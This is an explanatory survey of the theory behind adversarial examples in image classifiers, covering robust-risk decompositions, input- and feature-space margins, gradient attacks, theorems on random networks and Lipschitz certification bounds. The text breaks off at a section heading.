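# Why small input changes fool neural networks: robust-risk bounds, feature-space margins and the other theoretical explanations

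## What is an adversarial example, and how is robustness measured?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered very slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong, even though the correct answer has not changed. For example, a neural network may label a photograph of a panda correctly, then label it as something else after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to see. Engineers worry about this because they want to use such networks in cars, aircraft and hospitals. Theorists are puzzled that a classifier can be right on nearly all new photographs and still be wrong on near-copies of them.

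Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image, they searched for the smallest change, within the legal range of pixel values, that made the network output a wrong label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first empirical observation of the effect. Research on evading classifiers is older. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, trace it back to at least 2005 and suggest that interest surged after 2013 because the original and altered images looked so alike.

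One comparison in their paper shows why the finding needed a theory. On images of handwritten digits, the search produced changes of about 0.06 per pixel (a root-mean-square average, with pixel values running from 0 to 1), and the networks got every altered digit wrong, as the search intended. Surprisingly, random noise of the same size barely raised the error rate, from about 2% on the untouched digits to between 2.2% and 2.6%. Changing a digit by this amount is therefore harmless in almost every direction, but a few directions cause errors, and an optimiser finds them easily.

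According to the summary in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), an altered image that fools one network often fools others with a different architecture or training set, so quirks of a single training run are unlikely to explain the vulnerability. Shallow softmax regression, a linear model with no hidden layers, is also vulnerable, so depth cannot be the whole cause.

### Perturbations, norms and risk

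A classifier f takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes a score (a logit) for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score, and a tie counts as an error. An attacker may replace x with x + δ, provided that the perturbation δ satisfies ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the result is still a valid image. The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of δ, and the perturbation radius ε is the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single number in x, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ.

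A robustness figure has no meaning without a norm and a radius, because the same perturbation can have very different sizes under different norms. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. A common choice there is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, about 0.031, which lets every colour value change by up to eight steps on a scale of 256. A perturbation that uses the full allowance everywhere has an ℓ2 length of 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.7. Neither norm captures human perception. Researchers use them because nobody has a workable definition of "imperceptibly similar", as Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) concede in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

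Now let (x, y) be a fresh input and its true class, drawn at random from the population that the classifier will face.

- Standard risk is the probability that f(x) ≠ y.
- Robust risk is the probability that f(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. One minus this is robust accuracy.

Leaving the input alone (δ = 0) is one of the attacker's options, so every input that counts towards standard risk counts towards robust risk as well. The rest of robust risk comes from inputs that the classifier gets right as they stand but wrong somewhere within ε. Call the probability of these the boundary risk. The two groups do not overlap, and their probabilities add up:

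robust risk = standard risk + boundary risk.

Zhang and his co-authors introduced this decomposition and built a toy problem in which reducing one part increases the other. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε, and the true class alternates from strip to strip. A classifier that reproduces the strips exactly has a standard risk of 0, but every point lies within ε of a neighbouring strip, so the classifier's boundary risk and robust risk are both 1. A classifier that always outputs "positive" has a standard risk of 1/2 and a boundary risk of 0, so its robust risk is 1/2, which is lower than the first classifier's.

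### A changed prediction and a wrong prediction

The problem in that example is the definition. When an attacker pushes a point into the next strip, the true class changes, so a perfect classifier should change its prediction too. Papers on adversarial examples switch between requiring that the prediction change and requiring that it become wrong, and the two definitions disagree near a true class boundary.

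Suppose each input is a single number whose true class is "positive" if it is 0 or greater and "negative" if it is below 0. An attacker changes an input from 0.1 to −0.05, a change of 0.15. We can compare how two classifiers handle this change, one that is perfect and one that always outputs "positive".

| What counts as a successful attack | Perfect classifier | Always "positive" |
|---|---|---|
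| Prediction differs from the prediction on the original | yes | no |
| Prediction differs from the true class of the original | yes | no |
| Prediction differs from the true class of the altered input | no | yes |
| Prediction is wrong, and the true class has not changed | no | no |

The first row is the prediction-change definition, which Diochnos and his co-authors find in the 2013 discovery paper, among others. The robust risk above uses the second row, which they call the corrupted-instance definition, since it compares f(x + δ) with the original input's label y. They argue for the third row, the error-region definition, because only it guarantees that the classifier gets the altered input wrong. The first three definitions agree if the classifier is right on the original input and the true class is constant within the perturbation radius.

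When the conditions fail, the two measures of robustness can differ widely. Diochnos and colleagues give an example in which inputs are random strings of bits and the correct rule outputs "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the correct list has 2 bits and a learning algorithm has chosen a list of 40. The learned rule almost always outputs "no", and by their formula an attacker must flip about 20 bits on average to change its prediction, so it looks very robust. But the attacker never needs more than 3 flips to reach an input on which the learned rule is wrong.

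In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) included the last row of the table in their definition of adversarial risk. They fix a reference classifier g, which for images is human vision. A perturbation δ is adversarial only if f agrees with g on x, g gives x and x + δ the same class, and f disagrees with g on x + δ. Inputs that f already gets wrong without a perturbation contribute nothing, so this adversarial risk excludes standard error and is a stricter version of boundary risk.

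With this definition they prove that robustness and accuracy do not conflict. If g is the Bayes-optimal classifier (the one with the lowest achievable standard risk), then any classifier that minimises the sum of standard and adversarial risk is also Bayes-optimal. This is nearly true by construction, because g can never disagree with itself. Their result for the older definition is more informative. It shows that the conflict is also absent there if the data satisfy a margin condition, which requires some Bayes-optimal classifier to give the same answer everywhere within ε of practically every input. If no such classifier exists, putting enough weight on robustness reduces standard accuracy.

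They checked this on synthetic data consisting of two squares in the plane whose nearest edges are 2 apart. The labels were noisy enough that the best possible standard risk was 0.3. Linear classifiers trained for robustness kept a standard risk of 0.3 as long as ε was at most 1, half the gap between the squares. When ε was larger and robustness was weighted heavily, the standard risk rose.

Whether real photographs meet the margin condition has to be tested empirically. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies by Sharif and co-workers suggesting that CIFAR-10 violates it at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, roughly three times the usual 8/255, but they leave open whether it holds at the usual radius. Published robust accuracies rest on the assumption that perturbations don't change an image's true class, which seems safe for most photographs at 8/255. It is much less safe in theoretical arguments that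 let ε grow or that place the classes right next to each other.

### Margins in input space and feature space

Risk describes a classifier over a whole population. The corresponding quantity for a single input is a margin, and a deep network has several margins.

We can split a network into a feature extractor and a final linear layer. The feature extractor consists of every layer up to and including the last hidden one, and it turns the input x into a feature vector z, the list of activations of that last hidden layer. The linear layer then computes the score of class k as wₖ·z + bₖ, where wₖ is a list of weights and bₖ is a constant. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) use this split to describe the margins in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*.

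Picture two sheets of paper side by side. The left sheet is the input space and has a dot for the image x. The right sheet is the feature space and has a dot for z. On the left, the borders between the classes curve and fold. The input-space margin is the length of the shortest line from x to a border, or in other words the size of the smallest change to the image that alters the prediction. On the right, the borders are straight, because the last layer is linear, and the feature-space margin is the perpendicular distance from z to the nearest of them. The logit margin is not a distance on either sheet. It is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class, in other words the top score minus the runner-up. (Where the true label is known, one can put the true class in place of the predicted one. The two versions agree whenever the prediction is right, and the version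 with the label turns negative when the prediction is wrong.)

The logit margin and the feature-space margin can be determined by different classes. If the network predicts class i, the distance from z to the border with class j is the difference of the two scores divided by ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, and the feature-space margin is the smallest of these distances. (This holds for Euclidean distance; for other norms the divisor uses the dual norm.) Suppose the scores are 10 for "panda", 8 for "bear" and 6 for "cat", and the panda weights are at distance 1 from the bear weights and 4 from the cat weights. The logit margin is 10 − 8 = 2, the difference between the "panda" and "bear" scores. The border with "bear" is 2/1 = 2 away, but the border with "cat" is only 4/4 = 1 away, so the feature-space margin is 1. The logit margin is a fixed multiple of the feature-space margin only when all the weight vectors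 are equally far apart.

The logit margin can also be misleading because it depends on the scale of the last layer. Multiplying every weight and constant in that layer by ten raises the logit margin from 2 to 20 but doesn't change the predictions or the feature-space margin. A large logit margin alone is therefore not evidence of robustness.

What one wants to know is the distance on the left sheet, and for deep networks the exact value is out of computational reach. The distance on the right costs one pass through the network. Nothing in the definitions connects the two, since the feature extractor might send two almost identical images to opposite corners of the right-hand sheet. The Lipschitz constant limits how badly this can go. For a function g it is the smallest number L such that

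‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for every pair of inputs,

that is, the largest factor by which g can stretch a distance. It is the link that any guarantee from a feature-space margin back to the input has to use. Szegedy and colleagues computed such a factor for each layer of a network and multiplied the factors to get a bound for the whole. Three layers that each stretch distances at most twofold cannot together stretch them more than eightfold. They may well stretch them less, because the direction that the first layer stretches most need not be the one that the second layer stretches most. This makes the bound one-sided, as the 2013 paper already noted: a small product rules out adversarial examples below a certain size, and a large product proves nothing either way.

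### Robust risk as a count of small margins

The signed margin is the input-space margin, taken as positive if the classifier gets x right and negative if it gets x wrong. Robust risk is the probability that the signed margin is at most ε.

This follows from three cases. If the signed margin exceeds ε, the classifier is right on x and no allowed change alters its prediction, so x does not count toward the robust risk. If the margin is above 0 but no larger than ε, the classifier is right on x, but some allowed change moves x to a decision boundary, where a tie counts as an error. These inputs make up the boundary risk. If the margin is 0 or negative, the classifier is already wrong on the unchanged input, and these inputs make up the standard risk.

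Suppose five test inputs have signed margins of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and −0.2, and ε = 0.2. One margin is negative, so the standard risk is 1/5. Two more, 0.1 and 0.05, lie between 0 and 0.2, so the boundary risk is 2/5. The robust risk is the sum of the two, 3/5, and the robust accuracy is 2/5. The fifth input still counts as an error even though a change of 0.2 would alter its prediction, because the attacker can leave a misclassified input unchanged.

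The same five numbers give the robust risk at every radius. It is 1/5 at ε = 0, then rises to 2/5 at 0.05, 3/5 at 0.1, 4/5 at 0.4 and 1 at 0.9. A published figure gives only one point on such a curve, and two classifiers with equal robust accuracy at one radius can differ widely at another.

Ngnawé and colleagues ran what amounts to a test of this identity on real networks. They estimated each test image's margin with an attack that looks for the nearest border, counted the correctly classified images with a margin above 8/255, and compared their share with the robust accuracy measured by a separate set of attacks. The two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points on average for the CIFAR-10 models, and by about half a point for models trained on the similar CIFAR-100.

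### Attacks, and what an attack can prove

Most attacks use the gradient. In training, an optimiser computes how the loss (a smooth measure of error) varies with the network's weights and changes the weights to lower it. An attacker who has the network can instead compute how the loss varies with the pixels and change the pixels to raise it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts at x or at a random point within ε of it, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and takes a small step in a direction that increases the loss. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the step leaves the allowed region, the attacker projects back to the nearest point inside it. The attacker repeats this process for tens or hundreds of steps.

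Adversarial training runs this loop inside ordinary training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates it as a two-level problem, choosing the weights that minimise the average of the worst loss within ε of each training input. In practice, one runs PGD on each batch of training images and updates the weights using the altered images. The worst perturbation changes with the weights, but Danskin's theorem shows that, for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at that perturbation still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks often aren't continuously differentiable, and PGD finds only an approximately worst perturbation, so the theorem supports the method but doesn't fully apply to it.

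Measuring the finished network's robust accuracy also requires attacks. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that input, since anyone can run the network on the altered image and check the result. A failed attack is inconclusive, because the search may have missed an allowed perturbation that would have worked. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

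*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed how loose the bound had been in practice. Its test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, each with a different loss. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and the fourth is a random search that needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

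One cause of the inflated figures is the scale of the logits. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the true class approaches 1, and finite-precision arithmetic can round it to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Multiplying the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 model on which nearly all the gradient entries were zero and divided its logits by a constant, after which PGD gave a much more accurate estimate. One of AutoAttack's two PGD versions avoids the problem by using a loss that divides one difference of logits by another, so that the scale cancels.

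A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. A certificate proves that no perturbation up to some size, called the certified radius, changes the prediction on a given input. The certified radius can never exceed the true margin and is often well below it; *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes certificates as rigorous but often conservative. In the earlier example of five inputs with ε = 0.2, the true robust accuracy is 2/5. An attack that breaks the input with margin 0.05 but misses the one with margin 0.1 would give an estimate of 3/5. A method that certifies a radius of 0.3 for the input with margin 0.9, but only 0.15 for the one with margin 0.4, would guarantee only 1/5.

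## How can many tiny changes add up to a wrong prediction?

The simplest classifier with adversarial examples is a linear one, and its input-space margin has an exact formula. With two classes, it computes a score s(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of d weights and b is a constant, and predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever x is. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, an attacker changes the score most by moving every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Each input then shifts the score by ε|wᵢ| in the same direction, so the small shifts add up.

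In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy base their linear explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. If the weights on the d inputs have average size m, the score changes by ε·m·d, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. Given enough pixels, the score can change a lot even if each pixel moves by less than the rounding error of an 8-bit image file.

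### The margin formula and a worked example

For other norms we need the dual norm of the weights, written ‖w‖\*. It is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has size 1. A perturbation of size r can therefore lower the score by at most r‖w‖\*, and the best one lowers it by exactly that much. To bring a positive score s(x) down to zero, an attacker needs r‖w‖\* = s(x), so

input-space margin = |s(x)| / ‖w‖\*.

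The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

Suppose a linear classifier takes the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, and each of its weights is +1 or −1. An attacker moves every value by 8/255. If each move matches the sign of its weight, the score changes by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. If the attacker instead chooses each direction by coin flip, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.7. Matching the signs therefore makes the change larger by a factor of √3,072, or about 55.

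Suppose the score is 20. Random noise of this size would have to change the score by more than eleven times the typical amount to flip the prediction, which practically never happens. An attacker who knows the weights can flip it by moving each value only 20/3,072, or about 0.0065, which is less than two steps on the 256-step scale. The 2013 digit experiments showed the same contrast between optimised changes and random noise.

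The cancellation also suggests that training on noisy images should not help much. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training with random noise of ±ε on every pixel lowered the error rate only to 86.2%, whereas training on adversarial examples lowered it to 17.9%.

### Applying the linear attack to deep networks

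A deep network is not linear, but engineers build it from nearly linear components because this makes it easier to train. The most common one, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that networks built this way are too linear to resist an attack designed for a linear model. Their fast gradient sign method treats the loss as linear around x and takes a single step, δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x). For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the worst possible perturbation. On the digits, with ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the method produced error rates of 99.9% for a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% for the deeper network.

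The linear account also suggests why one adversarial example often fools several networks. If the effect of a change δ depends on w·δ, any δ that points roughly along w will work, and two networks that learn similar weights from similar data will share many such directions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by attacking a deep network and examining the digits that both it and a second classifier got wrong. A shallow softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network in 84.6% of these cases. A radial-basis-function network, which responds only to inputs near a stored pattern and is far from linear, did so in 54.3%. Guessing among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%, so even the far-from-linear network agreed much more often than chance. Near-linearity therefore seems to account for a good part of the agreement, but not all of it.

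### Does high dimension make every linear classifier fragile?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument accounts for growth in the worst-case change w·δ but not in the score w·x. The change grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but so does the score if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, so their ratio stays constant. They tested this with linear classifiers trained to separate 3s from 7s at two resolutions, 28 × 28 and 200 × 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took a perturbation of ℓ2 length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Per pixel that is about 0.16 in both cases, so multiplying the dimension by fifty made the classifier no easier to fool.

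They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier's weights are near zero in the left half and nearly equal to one another in the right half. Moving an image from the black class to the decision boundary turns its right half grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes.

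Whether the score grows as fast as the change an attack can cause depends on how well w and x line up. Without the constant b, the ℓ2 margin as a fraction of the input's length is |w·x| / (‖w‖ ‖x‖), the absolute cosine of the angle between w and x. If the weights are unrelated to the image, this value is typically about 1/√d, or 1.8% for CIFAR-10. If the weights follow a pattern in the image, it can stay the same however many pixels there are. For example, enlarging a digit spreads the same pattern over more pixels, and the learned weights follow it. A linear classifier in high dimensions can therefore be very fragile, but it doesn't have to be.

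Tanay and Griffin proposed a different cause, called boundary tilting. Real images vary a great deal in some directions of input space and hardly at all in others. A classifier can put large weights on the directions with little variation while losing almost no accuracy, because ordinary inputs never move far along them, but an attacker can change an input so that it does.

Suppose that the two classes sit at −1 and +1 on a first axis, and that every input lies within 0.001 of zero on a second axis. A classifier with weights (1, 0) gives the positive class a score of 1 and has a margin of 1. With weights (1, 50), the scores of the positive class are between 0.95 and 1.05, so this classifier also makes no errors. But the length of its weight vector is about 50, so its margin is only about 0.02. An attacker can move a positive input to the boundary by lowering the second coordinate by about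 0.02 and barely changing the first. In the margin formula, tilting the boundary increases ‖w‖\* without increasing the score. Tanay and Griffin calculated a less extreme case with normally distributed data, where the standard deviation along one axis was a thousandth of that along the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changed the predictions on only 0.2% of the inputs.

To test whether training does this, they varied the regularisation, the penalty that discourages large weights. They compared each learned classifier with a reference classifier that assigns each image to the class with the closer average image. With the strongest regularisation, the learned weight vector was only about 4° away from the reference. With the weakest, it was about 83° away and relied more on directions of low variance, and its adversarial perturbations looked like random noise. The test error was lowest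 at an intermediate level of regularisation. They therefore attributed the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting, and hypothesised that a nonlinear version of the same process affects deep networks.

One of their own experiments fits this diagnosis poorly. When they rescaled the digits before training so that every direction had equal variance, the classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, slightly better than without the rescaling, but changes of length 10⁻¹⁸ flipped its predictions. So a classifier can be extremely tilted and still generalise well to unaltered inputs. Random noise at that scale flips the predictions too, so this classifier lacks the gap between robustness to noise and robustness to attack that makes deep networks puzzling. In 2019, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* extended the idea to deep networks, conjecturing that adversarial training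 works by removing the tilt along low-variance directions.

### Is a trained network linear around its inputs?

Both accounts describe linear classifiers, and they apply to deep networks only if the score is roughly linear between the original input and the adversarial one. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of input space, but its gradient changes abruptly at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located these borders along lines through input space. The original image and its adversarial example lay in different linear regions, and the line between them crossed more borders than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account.

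Counting borders does not fully support that conclusion. The count shows that the network is not exactly linear along the attack direction, but not how much the gradient changes at each border. A curve made of a thousand short segments can still be almost straight. For a one-step attack to work, the gradient only has to change by less than its own length along the way, and mathematicians have proved that it does in networks with random weights.

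### Theorems on networks with random weights

These theorems concern an untrained network with random weights, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and a fixed input x with d numbers. The network has a single output f(x), whose sign is the prediction. A random network has no task, so x has no true class, and an adversarial example here is a small change to x that flips the sign of f(x).

For a random linear function, the cosine above gives the answer at once: the distance to the boundary is about ‖x‖/√d. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, by Daniely and Mehalel, splits the argument for nonlinear networks into three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

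- The output is small: |f(x)| is at most some constant a.
- The gradient at x is not small: its length is at least some constant C.
- The gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from x.

Suppose f(x) is positive and we move from x in a straight line against the gradient for a distance of 2a/C. The output first falls at a rate of at least C per unit of distance, and by the third fact the rate never drops below 2C/3. The output falls by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3 in total, which is more than a, so it ends up negative. If the entries of x are about 1 in size, x has length about √d, while a and C don't grow with d. The perturbation is therefore about ‖x‖/√d long. With a = C = 1 and d = 3,072, the attacker moves a distance of 2 from an input of length about 55.

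The third fact is the hardest to explain. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) do so in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, for a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. Each hidden neuron bends the output along its own weight vector, but the neurons enter the sum with random signs, so their effects largely cancel. The gradient has length about 1, and moving one unit changes it by only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, even in the most curved direction. The function is therefore almost linear over distances much shorter than ‖x‖, though it may be very complicated over distances comparable to ‖x‖. They present this as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. They add that for ReLU networks, a step in the same direction for every x would also work. This matches the "universal" perturbations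 that other researchers had found in practice, each of which fools a network on many different images.

The first theorem of this kind for ℓ2 perturbations, in Daniely and Schacham's *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), used a weaker version of the third fact. They proved that if each layer is much narrower than the one before, the gradient cannot become small near x, because only a few of the active neurons switch off and the rest are enough to carry a signal through. The gradient can still change direction, so their proof follows gradient flow, a path that keeps adjusting to the current gradient. They conjectured that the narrowing was unnecessary.

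Later work largely confirmed them. Bubeck and his co-authors covered wide networks with one hidden layer, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) then removed the width condition. All of these networks are fully connected, meaning every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gave the first such result for convolutional networks, and Daniely's 2026 paper with Mehalel shortened the distance.

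| Theorem | Network | Width condition | Perturbation size | How the proof reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the last | ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithms | Gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, smooth or ReLU | Fewer neurons than exponential in d; for ReLU also more than about d·log²d | ‖x‖/√d | One gradient step |
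| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth | Narrowest layer wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest | ‖x‖/√d | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, general activations | None relating width to d | A vanishing fraction of ‖x‖; explicit rate for Lipschitz activations | A step along the gradient |
| Daniely | Convolutional; ReLU at fixed depth, or odd activations with any layers after the first | None for odd activations; for ReLU, more channels than a logarithm of the input size | At most about ‖x‖/√(channels), less for typical inputs | Existence only |
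| *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* | Convolutional, smooth activations (not ReLU), fixed depth | Channels may not grow much from layer to layer | ‖x‖/√(total inputs), if most entries are not near 0 | One gradient step |

The input to a convolutional network is a grid of positions, each with a list of channel values (for a photograph, the red, green and blue intensities). Daniely's 2025 proof applies the same rotation to the channel list at every position of an input x. Because the first layer's weights are random and favour no direction, every rotated copy of x is statistically equivalent to x. If the activation functions are odd, meaning that negating the input negates the output, then half of the rotated copies have a positive output and half a negative one. In high dimensions, almost every rotation is close to any set containing half of the rotations,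 a property called isoperimetry. So x very probably has a near neighbour whose output has the opposite sign. The proof doesn't use the gradient, and it doesn't show where to find that neighbour.

The dimension in this theorem is the number of input channels, which severely limits what it covers, since colour photographs have only three. The version for odd activations requires an even number of channels. Using three anyway gives a guaranteed distance of more than twice the length of the input. This is uninformative because replacing x by −x always flips the sign of such a network, and that change is exactly twice the input's length. The 2026 theorem measures distance by the total number of inputs, which is much better for photographs, but it also requires the number of channels, including those of the input, to exceed a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions.

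The proof by Bartlett and colleagues also requires very large networks. It assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (C·ℓ·log d_max)^(240ℓ) neurons, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the width of the widest layer and C is an unspecified constant. Even with C = 1, one hidden layer and a widest layer of 3,072 neurons, this minimum is about 10²¹⁷. The theorem therefore describes a trend as networks grow and gives no figure for any network that could be built. They also proved that the trend depends on keeping the depth fixed. If the depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function, so no small change flips its sign.

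### What random weights leave unexplained

Daniely and Schacham compared their theorem with trained networks in a small experiment, using networks with 2 to 8 layers that told even digits from odd ones. They scaled every image to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√d was 1. For most of 1,000 test images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. This matches the order of magnitude the theorem predicts, but the experiment used only one value of d, so it could not show whether the distance scales as 1/√d in trained networks.

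The results for random networks might not carry over to trained ones. In a random network, the output is small relative to the gradient because the weights are independent of the input. Training makes the weights depend on the data, and it could in principle raise the scores faster than the gradients until the margins were large. The theorems cannot explain why ordinary training fails to do this, which depends on the solutions that gradient descent tends to find. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones.

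For some trained networks, the loss is clearly not close to linear around each input. Bubeck and colleagues point out that networks trained against one-step attacks become somewhat resistant to them but are still fooled by attacks that take many steps. If the loss were nearly linear, a single step would work about as well as many.

Random weights also fail to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks with independent random weights have nearly perpendicular gradients. A perturbation of length 1 that flips the first network's output would change the second network's output by only about 1/√d, so it would almost never fool both. Trained networks do share adversarial examples, so much of the direction of an attack must come from their training data.

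## What does a margin in feature space guarantee about the input?

If a trained network were close to linear, its gradient would be enough to estimate its input-space margins. A Lipschitz constant gives only a lower bound on these margins, but it doesn't require linearity. If the feature extractor stretches distances by at most a factor L, an input's margin in input space is at least its feature-space margin divided by L.

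Let h be the feature extractor, so that z = h(x), and suppose the network predicts class i for x. Write m(x) for the feature-space margin, the smallest score difference divided by ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ over all rival classes j. Distances are Euclidean (ℓ2) here unless stated otherwise. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that x + δ gets a different prediction. Then h(x + δ) lies on or beyond the border between class i and some rival, so it is at least m(x) away from h(x).
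2. By the definition of L, the distance between h(x) and h(x + δ) is at most L‖δ‖.
3. Therefore L‖δ‖ ≥ m(x), which means that ‖δ‖ ≥ m(x)/L.

No shorter perturbation can change the prediction, so

input-space margin ≥ feature-space margin / L.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this inequality to certify deep networks. If the feature-space margin is 2 and L is 10, the certified radius is 0.2.

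The inequality also bounds the robust risk. Give the feature-space margin a minus sign whenever the network misclassifies x. If this signed margin exceeds Lε, the network is right on x and the input-space margin exceeds ε, so x does not count towards the robust risk. Every input that does count must have a signed margin of Lε or less, and so

robust risk at ε ≤ probability that the signed feature-space margin is at most Lε.

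Suppose five test inputs have signed feature-space margins of 3, 2, 0.9, 0.4 and −1, with L = 10 and ε = 0.1. Then Lε = 1, three margins are at or below it, and the robust risk on these inputs is at most 3/5. If the best available bound on L were 256, the threshold would be 25.6, all five margins would fall below it, and the bound on the robust risk would be 1, which is uninformative. The probability in the bound is over fresh inputs. Margins on the training data can be larger, and relating the two requires a separate finite-sample argument.

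A second version uses the logit margin and a Lipschitz constant L for the whole map from image to logits. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that the prediction cannot change within a distance of (logit margin)/(√2 · L). The √2 appears because an attacker can lower the top score and raise the runner-up at the same time. If the logits can move a total distance of D, the most damaging change moves each of these two by D/√2, which narrows the gap by √2 · D. The feature-space version is never worse if L is computed by bounding the final layer by its own norm, because ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ is at most √2 times that norm.

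### Why the layer-by-layer bound is loose

Using the inequality requires an upper bound on L. The usual bound is the product of layer factors that Szegedy and colleagues used. When a network adds the outputs of two branches, their factors add, so a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, has a factor of 1 plus that layer's factor.

For a linear layer, the factor is the spectral norm, the most by which the layer can lengthen any vector. Power iteration estimates it by starting with a random vector, then repeatedly applying the layer and its transpose and rescaling the result to length 1. The vector turns towards the direction that the layer stretches most. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, but a certificate needs an upper bound, so Tsuzuku and colleagues add an error term. With one random start, they can guarantee only about a 20% probability that this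 term is large enough. If they use 128 starts and take the largest of the resulting bounds, the chance of failure is below 10⁻¹².

Suppose a feature extractor has eight layers, each with a norm of 2. The product of the norms is 2⁸ = 256, so a feature-space margin of 2 certifies a radius of only 2/256, or about 0.008. The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller. Suppose each layer acts on two numbers, with odd layers doubling the first and halving the second, and even layers doing the reverse. Every layer still has a norm of 2, but each pair of layers cancels out, so the stack leaves its input unchanged. Its true constant is therefore 1, and the margin of 2 guarantees a radius of 2.

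Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much this matters on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. They compared the certified radius with the smallest adversarial perturbation that an attack found, and split the gap into three factors:

| Source of looseness | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer bound instead of the true global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
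| Global constant instead of the local one around each input | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local bound instead of the attack's perturbation size | 1.82 | 1.15 |

For the ordinary network, the three factors multiply to about 80, which matches the ratio of the median perturbation found (0.97) to the median certified radius (0.012). The individual factors are approximate, because the true constants could not be computed and the largest gradients found were used instead. Even so, nearly all of the looseness came from multiplying the layer norms. The right-hand column shows a network trained with a penalty on this bound, for which the bound was nearly tight. The looseness therefore depends on the trained weights as well as on the bounding method.

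### What a local bound gains

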